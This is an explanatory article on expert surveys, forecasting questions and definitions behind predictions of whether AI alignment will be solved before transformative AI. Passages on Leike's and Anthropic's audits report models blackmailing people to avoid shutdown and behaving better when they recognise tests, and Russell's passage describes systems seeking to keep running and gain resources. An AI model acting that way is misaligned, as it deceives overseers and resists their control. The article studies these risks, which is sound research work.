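# Surveys and forecasts of whether AI alignment will be solved before transformative AI

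## What is being forecast and how the numbers are made

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a well-known version of the problem in 2014. Survey respondents have since read a summary of his version, which says the trouble with advanced AI is that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a system trained to raise a company's customer-satisfaction scores may learn to do so by pleasing customers, or by pestering unhappy ones until they change their rating. Some older forecasting questions call much the same difficulty the control problem.

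Mistakes of this kind are a nuisance in a weak system, because people notice them and retrain the system or switch it off. They are more worrying in systems that are better than their overseers at planning, persuasion or breaking into computers, because the overseers may not notice the mistakes or may be unable to undo them. Alignment therefore needs to be solved before such systems arrive. A solution in 2045 would be in time if they arrive in 2060, but ten years late if they arrive in 2035. So a forecast about alignment usually involves two uncertain dates and the order in which they fall.

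### The deadline has several names

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Because the definition depends on effects, it would include a fairly narrow system that reorganised the economy but not a machine that could do anything if nobody deployed it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but each forecaster sets a different test for it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count a system as AGI if it can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. It does not have to pursue its own goals or change the economy. The news site Cybernews used an easier test when it polled AI researchers in October 2026,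 which a system passes if it can do a broad range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report on the poll, some respondents said that AGI in this sense already exists, which would mean that the deadline for solving alignment before AGI has passed.

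High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the most precisely defined of the three, exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts, a research group, chose this wording for its first survey of AI researchers, partly because it feared that people in earlier surveys had taken the term to mean something much less demanding (*2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

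The forecast date remains uncertain even with this careful wording. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which it calls full automation of labor. As defined, that is almost the same event as HLMI, yet respondents in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys put it more than sixty years later. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who reported the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, do not know why. They suggest that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation", or may think about adoption despite the instructions.

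The probability that alignment will be solved "before" advanced AI depends on which form of AI sets the deadline. If AI has to pass through some weaker form of AGI on the way to HLMI, then a solution that arrives before the weaker form also arrives before HLMI. A consistent forecaster therefore gives a solution before HLMI at least as high a probability as a solution before weak AGI, and often a much higher one. A difference between two published percentages with different deadlines does not by itself show that the forecasters disagree. Sarma and colleagues caution, though, that definitions explain only some of the spread, since people with the same training, in the same organisation, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

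### Expert surveys

The largest series of expert surveys on this subject is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. To find experts for the 2023 wave, the team gathered about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at six leading AI venues. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, but 1,607 of the emails bounced or failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15%.

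The 15% who responded may differ from the rest, since people who worry about AI might be keener to fill in a questionnaire about it. To reduce this risk, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team offered everyone $50 after a pilot in which paid invitations drew many more replies. Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, writes in AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* on its methods that about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so at most about a tenth of the sample can have been committed safety researchers.

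This is a good reply to the charge that activists swamped the survey, but it is weaker on other gaps in the sample. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates at 84% of it, and both groups differ somewhat from other respondents in their views. A newer gap, which reminder emails cannot fix, may matter more. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the 2024 wave, relays the researchers' warning that their sample probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names.

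Turning the answers into one number takes a different procedure for each type of question. For a Likert item, where the respondent picks a point on a fixed scale such as "much easier" to "much harder", the result is the share of people who chose each option. For a probability, it is usually the median or the mean. Dates need more work. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 15 years, 50% within 40 and 90% within 100. The analysts fit a smooth curve F(t) through the three points (a gamma distribution, which is defined only for positive times and can have a long tail), so that F(t) is that person's probability that the event has happened after t years. They then average the curves of all n respondents,

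A(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n,

and report the year in which A(t) reaches 50%. The result is easy to misread as the year that the typical respondent named. If a third of respondents gave almost no chance to the next fifty years, the average could reach 50% in that time only once the other two thirds stood at 75%. Respondents who wrote "never" stay in the calculation with a date 100 million years away.

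The wording of a question also affects forecasts, which is called a framing effect. In 2016 AI Impacts asked half the sample when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and the median answer was 40 years away. It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, and the median answer was 30%. Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so in 2023 AI Impacts gave them equal weight.

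Most results also come from fewer people than the headline sample size, because ESPAI keeps its questionnaire short by putting most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. For a share p from a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). At a share of 50%, that is 2.7 percentage points for the 1,329 people who answered the 2023 question on how much society should prioritise safety research, and nearly 10 points for the 103 in the Cybernews poll. The formula covers only chance variation from random sampling and doesn't account for people who never replied.

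Some survey percentages are predictions of other people's judgments, not probabilities of the event itself. One question on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, asked panelists to predict what share of their fellow panelists would later judge that a given scenario had come about. The institute's report first presented the results as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, then corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment under the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

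### Forecasting sites and play-money markets

Metaculus, which hosts the best-known questions on alignment, lets anyone sign up and enter a probability instead of surveying a sample. Forecasters can change their probabilities whenever they like. Each question has written criteria, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract, that fix in advance what will count as yes and what as no. If the facts turn out too unclear to decide, administrators resolve the question as ambiguous. If events overturn one of its assumptions, they annul it. Nobody receives a score in either case.

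The community prediction, the single figure displayed, is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Forecasters can see everyone else's number, so their forecasts are less independent than survey answers. But they also build up a record, and can find out if they are habitually wrong. That check is nearly useless for the questions covered here, because very few of them have resolved. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting in general. On alignment questions, someone who expects failure to end in catastrophe also gains nothing from a good score afterwards.

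Prediction markets get their forecasts from trading. Traders who think the price of "yes" is too low buy, which raises it, and the price settles when nobody wants to trade further. On play-money markets such as Manifold, users bet a currency with no cash value, and whoever creates a market writes its rules. Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* resolves a year after Metaculus declares that AGI has arrived, based on whether leading researchers and leading AI systems say they have agreed on a clear plan to keep further development safe. The creator intends to judge this mainly by asking three AI systems. The market is void if there is no AGI by 2050, so its price estimates the probability that they will agree on a plan if AGI arrives by then, whether or not the plan is good.

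The two designs also weigh people differently. The forum post *Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic who says Metaculus users can't bet more when they are more confident, so a stranger making things up counts as much as an expert. The same passage includes the reply that taking the median with one vote per user filters out most cranks. A market lets confident users bet more, but it is also easier for one stubborn, well-funded user to move.

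### Informal polls

Alignment researchers are a small group, so general surveys of AI researchers include few of them. Polls aimed at them are usually posted on a forum or emailed to people at a handful of organisations. Such a poll can put detailed questions to the people who know the problem best, but often there is no list of who could have answered, and so no response rate. The respondents may also know one another, read the same websites and have chosen their careers because they think the problem is serious. The results cover only those who chose to reply, so a margin of error computed for a random sample does not apply.

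### Medians and means

The results of all these surveys and forecasts depend on how individual answers are combined, which headlines tend to leave out. For example, five forecasters might put the chance that researchers will solve alignment before AGI at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 60%. A headline could truthfully report either the median (the middle value), which is 2%, or the mean (the sum divided by five), which is 13.8%.

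If the optimist moves from 60% to 90%, the mean rises from 13.8% to 19.8% and the median stays at 2%. If instead the middle forecaster moves from 2% to 4%, the median doubles and the mean rises only to 14.2%. Weighting can also change the median. If the site counted the forecasters at 5% and 60% twice because they had forecast most recently, the median would rise from 2% to 5% without anyone changing their mind.

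The median better describes a typical forecaster and is little affected by typing errors and jokes. The mean reflects the one person in five who is hopeful, which matters if that person knows something the others don't. Gaps of this size occur in practice. On the Metaculus page for *Will the control problem be solved*, the mean is more than four times the median. A reader who sees a figure attributed only to "forecasters" should check whether it is a mean or a median before comparing it with other figures.

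### Four questions that sound alike

Much of the confusion about these forecasts comes from treating answers to different questions as answers to the same one. This section distinguishes four quantities and gives an example question for each.

- The difficulty of alignment: "How hard do you think this problem is, compared to other problems in AI?" This is the ESPAI wording.
- The state of the field: "Is alignment research on course to have a solution ready when it is needed?"
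- The probability of a solution before a deadline: "Will the control problem be solved before the creation of 'weak' Artificial General Intelligence?" This is the Metaculus title.
- The probability of catastrophe without a solution: "If AGI arrives and nobody has solved alignment, how likely is human extinction or a permanent loss of control?"

The answer to one question on this list does not determine the answers to the others. A researcher who thinks alignment is no harder than machine translation may still think it unlikely to be solved in time because she expects AGI in two years. Another may think it is the hardest problem in the field but not be worried, because he expects AGI in a century. Someone may also be sure that no solution will come in time and doubt that much harm will follow.

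The catastrophe question has a trap of its own. ESPAI does not ask respondents to suppose that alignment has failed. One of its questions is about the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. That is the chance of failure and disaster together:

P(disaster through failure) = P(no solution in time) × P(disaster, given no solution in time).

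As a hypothetical example, a person might think a condition has an 80% chance of being met and an outcome has a 25% chance if it is. She could then consistently answer 20%, the product, to the ESPAI question and 25% to the conditional one. Readers can't infer her view of alignment research from the 20% alone, because a 25% chance of the condition and an 80% chance of the outcome given that condition would produce the same answer.

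The table lists the main surveys and forecasting questions. For 2016, it gives the number of people who answered individual questions, because respondents saw random subsets of them.

| Source | Year | Who answered | How many | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, first wave; AI Impacts | 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 213 to 232 on each question about the years after HLMI | Difficulty of alignment; catastrophe; date of HLMI |
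| ESPAI, second wave; AI Impacts | 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | Difficulty of alignment; catastrophe; date of HLMI |
| ESPAI, third wave; Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | Difficulty of alignment; catastrophe; date of HLMI |
| ESPAI, fourth wave; Portfolio | 2024, published 2026 | Authors at the same six venues | 2,052 replies, 1,580 analysed | Catastrophe; date of HLMI |
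| Control problem before weak AGI; Metaculus | Open question | Any registered user | 212 | Solution before a deadline |
| Cybernews poll; Playtech | 2026 | Authors of AI papers and preprints | 103 | Date of AGI; long-run effect of AI |

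## What would count as alignment being solved

In December 2025 Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. He thought current methods would be enough to keep AI systems under human control. The next month Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, published *Alignment is not solved*. According to Transformer's 2026 news article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Garriga-Alonso has found alignment "much easier than expected". Leike was also more optimistic than he had ever been. They disagree about AI that is more capable than people. Leike's methods rely on people reading and understanding what a model produces, and he expects many of these methods to stop working when people can't.

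A forecaster who gives a 30% chance that alignment will be solved by 2035 has to settle this disagreement and several others first, or the 30% has no definite meaning.

### The choices behind the word

Leike and Garriga-Alonso disagree about which systems a solution has to cover. In Anthropic's automated audits of its current models, one AI system gets a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to push the model into misbehaving, and another grades the transcript. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best there is, and Anthropic's models improved a great deal on it during 2025. He also reports that agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful steps of its own such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, fell to almost nothing in the autumn of 2025. His colleague Evan Hubinger begins *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* by granting that most current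 language models are "pretty well aligned". Under a definition that covered only existing models, alignment could therefore have counted as solved at the start of 2026, even though the people who had aligned those models said it was not.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a solution in terms of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. People have solved the problem once they have built superintelligent agents, kept control of them, gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and learned to draw out the agents' main useful abilities safely. In his terms, people have avoided the problem if nobody builds such agents, and handled it if they build them but can trust them only with, say, mathematics in a locked-down setting. In a yes-or-no forecast of whether alignment will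 be solved, both of these outcomes fall under "no" along with failure, although neither is a disaster.

Carlsmith doesn't ask for a method that also works on the most powerful AI physically possible. He thinks people shouldn't try to plan that far ahead, and that a safe superintelligence could either do the planning for them or warn them that it can't.

The required level of assurance varies even more. *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* (Froolow, 2022), which collected data for an economic model of AI risk, asked respondents in which year there would be "a method which provably creates Aligned AGIs". Thomas Kwa, who answered the survey, objected that nobody needs a proof. He quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who calls an AGI safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Soares was following Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *AGI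 Ruin* sets a similarly weak standard of a significant chance that at least one person survives. Both chose such weak standards to emphasize that, in their view, the field is not on course to meet even those.

Stuart Russell sets a much stricter standard than Soares. In December 2025, according to Transformer, he said that companies would have to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to bring the danger down to what society accepts from nuclear reactors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Dividing that by a million gives one in four million. The outcomes being compared are not quite the same, but a system could meet Soares's standard and miss Russell's by a factor of about two million.

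Definitions also differ on whether a method must be in use or only known. Froolow's item is met when it becomes possible to build an AGI and know that it is aligned, even if doing so is neither practical nor economic. Leike holds that "knowing how to do it is not enough to win" and that only the actual alignment of the models counts. Carlsmith's definition falls in between. It requires that someone has built the agents and can use them safely, but not that anyone has cured a disease with them or that other developers have adopted the method. He accepts the odd consequence that one company could solve alignment when another company's rogue system was already loose and about to win.

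Definitions of alignment also differ on whose values the system should serve. If alignment means doing what developers or users intend, an AI general that invades a neighbouring country on a dictator's orders may be perfectly aligned. In Carlsmith's terms, it goes rogue only when it ignores the dictator or refuses to hand back the army. At the other extreme, what he calls complete alignment requires the AI to share all the values that people would endorse after unlimited reflection.

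The argument for requiring complete alignment depends on the claim that nobody could restrain or correct a superintelligence with long-term goals of its own. If so, any small error in its values would shape the entire future. Carlsmith does not accept this claim. He thinks limits on what an AI can do, rules it will not break, and the ability to switch it off could each contribute to safety, so its values need not be perfect.

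Reasonable choices of who judges whether alignment is solved can produce opposite verdicts. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* brought together 11 people sceptical of AI catastrophe and 11 worried about it, and either group could pass for a qualified panel. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions, and the worried group were experts recommended by staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement.

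### A panel of fifteen experts

Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, sketched a test in 2022 that makes the required confidence explicit. Fifteen recognized experts in AI safety look at a proposed solution. Each gives a probability that transformative AI built with it would increase human flourishing, on two assumptions: that developers release it within the next five years, and that no malevolent person interferes. If Pᵢ is the probability from expert i, the proposal passes when

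(P₁ + P₂ + … + P₁₅) / 15 ≥ X,

where X is 75%, 85% or 95%, depending on how strict the asker wants to be. Apart Research offered this as a first attempt and asked readers to help improve it.

One advantage of the test is that experts judge a specific proposal. But "human flourishing" covers much more than alignment. An expert who was sure the AI would do exactly what its users wanted, but expected mass unemployment to follow, might still answer 40%.

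The average also makes the verdict depend on who is invited. Suppose the pool consists of optimists who would say 90% and pessimists who would say 20%. A panel of twelve optimists and three pessimists averages 76%, so the proposal passes at the lowest threshold. Replacing one optimist with a pessimist lowers the average to just over 71%, and the proposal fails. No mixture of the two groups could reach 95%.

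### Interviews with leading researchers

In 2020 Rohin Shah, then a safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, wrote a question for a forecasting competition run by the research organisation Ought. He imagined talking every year to the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia, and answering three yes-or-no questions after each conversation.

1. Is this person's work related to AGI?
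2. Does this person broadly understand the main concerns of the safety community?
3. Does this person agree that at least one concern is still unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until someone solves it?

He would then divide the number of people with three yeses by the number with a yes to the first question. The forecast was the year in which this fraction would reach one half.

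Shah was asking when researchers would come to share the concerns, not when the concerns would go away. He thought researchers had to share them before companies would accept the extra cost of safer methods or governments would regulate. The third question does contain a test of "solved", because a researcher who understands the concerns and answers no thinks that none of them should still delay building superintelligence. But a low value of Shah's fraction doesn't by itself show that alignment is solved, since the fraction is also low when researchers have never heard of the problem.

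Suppose 1,000 of the researchers work on something related to AGI, 300 of them understand the concerns, and 240 of those think one is unsolved. The fraction is 24%, and it falls to 6% if the 240 later drops to 60. A better reading leaves out everyone who doesn't understand the concerns, so the share falls from 80% to 20%. Alignment would count as solved once the share fell below half. Shah did not propose this reversal, though one commenter on the competition at first misread his fraction as leaving out the same people. The commenter looked at the twenty most-cited AI researchers and guessed that seven of the nine who qualified would share a concern. After correcting the mistake and allowing for industry researchers, who seemed less worried, the commenter put the fraction at between a quarter and a third.

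Shah's question did not test whether alignment would succeed. Under his rules, the answer would be "after 2100" if superintelligent AI killed everyone before the fraction reached half, and also if it turned out perfectly benevolent and everyone saw that there had been nothing to worry about. After reading the comments, Shah put 40% on that answer, up from 35%.

Some commenters thought that most AGI researchers might already agree, and cited an older survey in which 36% of 72 people at AGI workshops expected human-level AI to be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Shah replied that many people think "we should be careful with wildly important technologies" without knowing the particular dangers. That is why he asked his second question, which an ordinary questionnaire can't easily copy. Another commenter found that concern was common among researchers who train AI by trial and error and rare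 among those who worked on language, so the result would depend heavily on whose work counted as related to AGI.

### A resolution council

Both of these tests fix in advance what the judges have to say. A resolution council is instead a group of trusted experts who agree to settle a question later by their own judgment, when no written rule could settle it well. The group behind the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, an early, volunteer-run version, gave an example. Suppose someone predicts in 2000 that by 2020 a program could learn superhuman Othello purely by playing against itself. In 2020 the technology exists, but nobody has bothered to build the program. Under a strict reading, the prediction has failed. A council could rule that the program would have worked, which is what the forecaster was trying to predict.

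*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list that the consultancy Arb Research wrote for Open Philanthropy, applies the device to alignment. One question is whether at least 85% of alignment researchers will consider alignment to be solved by 2028, 2033, 2037 or 2042. The answer is the council's best estimate, which Arb expects to track future surveys like those of AI Impacts. The list repeats the question for intent alignment, which concerns only whether an AI is trying to do what people want. Metaculus later developed some of the questions for its own forecasters.

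The council in this design estimates how many researchers think alignment is solved, rather than deciding that itself, and each researcher may define "solved" differently. Relying on researchers' opinions makes the question easy to settle if someone runs a good survey, and it allows for solutions that nobody has imagined yet. But a minority of just over 15% can prevent a yes resolution, and a forecaster has to predict opinion in a small profession whose membership may change a lot by 2042.

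Leaving more to the council also has a drawback, which *Types of specification problems in forecasting* presents as part of a trade-off. An unambiguous question can miss what the asker wanted to know, while a looser one lets the arbiter follow the asker's purpose but leaves forecasters guessing how the arbiter will read it. Someone also has to recruit the council and keep it going until 2042.

### Five hard cases

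None of the three proposals includes judgments on difficult cases. The entries below follow from the proposals' wording, with Shah's interviews read in reverse as described above.

| Case | Panel of fifteen | Interviews, reversed | Resolution council |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method works on AGI but not beyond it | Solved, unless the experts expect a stronger successor to undo the gains | Not solved | No rule; a no is likely if many researchers have superintelligence in mind |
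| AGI helped to find the solution | Solved, if the experts trust it | Solved, if it comes before superintelligence | Solved from the date when 85% accept it |
| A leading developer does not use a known solution | Solved, unless the experts mark it down for a careless rival | Solved | No rule; each researcher decides |
| A 10% chance of failure remains | Can pass at 75% and 85%, fails at 95% | Each researcher decides | Each researcher decides |
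| Systems behave well in every test but nobody can inspect them | Solved, if the average is high enough | Not solved, if most see this as a reason to wait | No rule; each researcher decides |

The tests differ most clearly on a method that works only up to AGI. Shah's third question covers superintelligent AGI, so a method that fails there leaves a concern open. The panel considers only a release within five years and might never reach the question of superintelligence. Such a method could still be enough. Leike argues that people don't have to align superintelligence directly. They have to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they trust more than themselves to do it, and let it work out the rest. On this plan, people would finish their part of the work while alignment was still unsolved by Shah's standard.

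One plan is to use AGI to help solve alignment. OpenAI announced this strategy in July 2023, when it gave a new team four years to make superintelligence safe. In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who then led the team with Ilya Sutskever, describes the central step as building a trustworthy AI researcher at roughly human level. A solution that depends on AGI necessarily comes too late if the deadline is AGI, but it may be in time if the deadline is superintelligence.

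The experts would also have to decide whether to believe an AI-made solution. A commenter on Leike's essay points out that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. The copies' judgment would affect every step of the work, down to what to plot and which results to flag, so checking a few important decisions would not be enough. A panel that relied on the same model to check the proof would have no protection against these shared mistakes. This is a serious objection to calling alignment solved on the day an AI-made solution appears, though less so if other models or people later reproduce the result.

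The panel's question assumes that no malevolent person interferes, but its wording doesn't settle how to treat a developer who ignores a known solution. A company in a hurry is not malevolent, so an expert could reasonably subtract something for the harm that its AI might do. Another expert might think the question is only about AI built with the proposed method. Shah's interviews avoid this ambiguity by asking only whether people have solved the concern, but the answer would be yes even if every leading company had skipped the safe method because it was slower.

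No one can judge a small remaining chance of failure without knowing whether it applies to one AI system or all of them. The panel's threshold applies to transformative AI as a whole, but engineers are more likely to state a risk for each system, and these risks accumulate. If each of fifty new systems has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A 1% chance of failure could therefore pass the strictest of Apart Research's thresholds if it covers all systems, or fail the loosest if it applies to each system. The other two tests leave each researcher to choose both the acceptable chance of failure and what it covers.

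The last case is the closest to current practice. Leike's evidence comes mostly from tests, and a model that recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better in it than elsewhere. Anthropic removed a set of training data that had caused much of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.5, and the finished model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. Using methods that look inside the model, Leike's team estimated that the effect was small compared with the overall progress. Without this inspection, the good test results would be weaker evidence. Shah might have missed the issue altogether in his 2020 interviews. He did not require researchers to understand inner alignment, the worry that a system trained to behave well may have learned some other goal, because the safety community had not yet agreed that it mattered.

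### Objections to drawing a line at all

Kwa's other complaints about the Froolow survey concern a second question, which asked in what year someone would invent a test for misalignment so good that deploying a misaligned AGI would never look attractive. Kwa doubted that such a test would end the danger, since people might distrust the result and deploy the system anyway. The test would also have to predict real-world behaviour beyond what current benchmarks cover. It would probably need far better tools than today's for looking inside AI systems, and those tools would also help people align the systems.

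The chance of getting at least one of the test and the solution depends on whether the same breakthrough would produce both. If each has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. If the same breakthrough would produce both, it is 30%. Kwa also noted that AGI would speed up the research enormously, and expected the test within days of the release of an aligned superintelligence. Respondents who thought this way would name a year for the test that mostly reflected when they expected AGI. Kwa wanted the question to assume that AGI had not been developed.

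A more general objection is that neither AGI nor a solution to alignment will arrive on a particular day. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that there will be no distinct AGI moment and that no single "magic" insight will solve AI safety. Garriga-Alonso similarly argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because models have improved smoothly. Leike also expects the automated researcher to come from many small improvements to existing models.

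Amodei's view is a reason against letting researchers declare success by degrees, based on weaker systems. He thinks problems are especially likely when AI systems go from less powerful than people to more powerful, because they can then do much more, including hide what they are doing. Even if progress is smooth up to that threshold, the old methods can fail beyond it, and researchers using such a definition would have no warning.

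Even people who expect alignment to be solved gradually have to decide what counts as solved if they want a forecast. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) describes three options, each with drawbacks. Question writers can leave the terms vague and accept that forecasters will be predicting slightly different things. They can define the terms precisely, which takes a great deal of work. Or they can ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, which takes even more work and bores the forecasters. *Improving judgments of existential risk* similarly concludes that policymakers need a varied portfolio of questions, because rigorous answers to the most important ones may take decades.

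Overlapping questions seem the best of these options for alignment. A policymaker would learn more from a yes in Shah's reversed interviews and a no from the strictest panel than from either answer alone. Overlapping questions would also suit a gradual process, because people can ask them repeatedly and see how the answers change.

The Arb Research list has one question tied to AI revenue rather than calendar years. It asks what share of alignment researchers will consider alignment solved when the revenues of AI companies first reach 0.2%, 2% and 20% of US GDP. The answers would show whether confidence in alignment was keeping up with the spread of AI. The thresholds are hard to apply, however, because it is unclear which revenue should count. A note to the question puts the combined 2023 revenues of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia at $638 billion, nearly 3% of GDP. If all of that counts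 as AI revenue, AI companies had passed the first two thresholds before anyone could make a forecast.

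## Whether researchers think alignment is harder than other AI problems

In both 2022 and 2023, 57% of the AI researchers who answered ESPAI rated the alignment problem harder than other problems in AI, and in 2022 only 14% rated it easier. AI Impacts showed respondents a passage by Stuart Russell and asked about the problem it describes, rather than about alignment in general, so the meaning of the 57% depends on that passage.

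### The passage and its three questions

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reproduces the passage in full. Russell is concerned that machines will become very good at making decisions, not that they will develop "spooky emergent consciousness". In his sense, a good decision has a high expected score on the system's utility function, a numerical measure of how desirable each outcome is. He sees two difficulties. The utility function may not match human values, which are at best "very difficult to pin down". And any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep running and to acquire resources, because both help it complete its task, whatever that task is.

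Russell then explains in one dense sentence why a small omission from the utility function can do great harm. Suppose that n variables describe a situation and the objective depends on only k of them. An optimizing system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. A hospital makes a simple example. A scheduling system divides 100 staff hours a day between operations (x₁) and cleaning (x₂), and its objective f counts only operations. It has to

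maximise f(x₁) subject to x₁ + x₂ = 100.

Every extra hour of operating raises f, so the best schedule is x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0. The objective gives cleaning zero weight, so even the smallest gain in operations outweighs any loss of hygiene. If cleaning had its own budget, the system would have no reason to change it. Adding cleaning to the objective solves this case, but the same thing could happen to the next variable the designers forgot, perhaps the surgeons' sleep. Russell compares the result to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas.

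Respondents then say whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem today, and how hard the problem is. The first question has two negative answers ("not a real problem" and "not an important problem") and three positive ones. The other two use five-point scales with "as other problems" in the middle. AI Impacts doesn't specify the other problems, so one researcher may compare alignment with the average problem in AI, another with the hardest, and a third with her own current work.

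None of the three questions contains the phrase "the alignment problem". Grace and colleagues used it when reporting the results in their January 2024 preprint on the 2023 wave, writing that a majority thought the alignment problem was harder than other problems. In the version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, they instead called the problem "Russell's description of a key concern with highly advanced AI".

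The later wording is more accurate. Russell's passage is about giving a system the right objective and leaves out inner alignment, which is whether the system learns that objective. A researcher could think that Russell's problem is easy and inner alignment very hard, but their answers would reflect only the first opinion. The passage also joins a claim about human values to a claim about self-preservation and resources, so someone who answers "harder" may have either in mind.

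### The answers from 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts gives the complete answers for 2022:

| Question | Lowest answer | Second lowest | Middle | Second highest | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | Not a real problem: 4% | Not important: 14% | Moderately important: 24% | Very important: 37% | Among the most important in the field: 21% |
| How valuable is it to work on today? | Much less: 10% | Less: 30% | As valuable as others: 33% | More: 19% | Much more: 8% |
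| How hard is it? | Much easier: 5% | Easier: 9% | As hard as others: 29% | Harder: 31% | Much harder: 26% |

The median respondent in 2022 therefore thought that the problem was very important, harder than other problems and about as valuable to work on.

According to AI Impacts, two thirds of researchers surveyed in 2016 called the problem at least moderately important, and a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. By 2022, those shares had risen to 82% and 60%. Grace and colleagues report that respondents also rated the problem harder in 2022 than in 2016. Both surveys covered authors at the same two conferences and used the same passage.

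The answers changed much less between 2022 and 2023. For the lower ratings, the 2023 column gives 100% minus the combined share of the two highest answers.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the most important problems in the field | 21% | 13% |
| Very important | 37% | 41% |
| Any lower rating of importance | 42% | 46% |
| Much harder than other problems | 26% | 21% |
| Harder | 31% | 36% |
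| As hard, easier or much easier | 43% | 43% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who thought the problem harder than others did not change, but five percentage points moved from "much harder" to "harder". This shift may be chance. If about as many people answered the question on difficulty as answered the separate one on safety research (263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023), the 95% margin of error on the change would be nearly six points. For the answer "among the most important problems", it would be about five points, so the fall from 21% to 13% is probably real. Respondents in 2023 also gave less probability to extremely good or bad long-run outcomes of HLMI than those in 2022. They may have been less inclined to choose the strongest answer available.

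The table stops at 2023 and so leaves out the 2024 wave, the subject of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

### Important and hard, but not more valuable to work on

In 2022, 58% of survey respondents put the alignment problem in the top two categories of importance, and 57% thought it harder than other AI problems. Yet only 27% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, while 40% thought it less valuable. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023.

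These answers look odd together, but they don't contradict each other. The value of working on a problem depends on how much the work would change. Roughly,

value of one more year of work = importance × increase in the chance of a solution.

Difficulty can lower the value of working on a problem. If solving problem A is worth ten times as much as solving problem B, but a year of work raises the chance of solving A by 0.1 percentage points and the chance of solving B by 1 point, the year is worth the same on either. A researcher who sees no promising way to start on Russell's problem might therefore reasonably call it very important, much harder than other AI problems, and less valuable to work on.

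Difficulty is probably only part of the explanation, though. Between 2016 and 2022, respondents came to see the problem as harder, more important, and more valuable to work on. The rise in perceived importance may have outweighed the extra difficulty.

Another explanation is timing. The question is about the value of working on the problem "today", and someone who expects powerful AI to be far off may prefer to wait until researchers know what such systems look like. Some evidence for this reading comes from a different part of the 2016 survey, where AI Impacts asked how far people's concerns about AI risk were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 118 people who answered, 74 went on to describe the most important misunderstandings. AI Impacts sorted their descriptions into categories, and some fitted more than one. The four largest specific categories were:

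- People underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress (13 descriptions).
- People think AI will be in control of us or in conflict with us (11).
- People overestimate the state of the art in some other way (10).
- People underestimate the distance to general, open-ended abilities (9).

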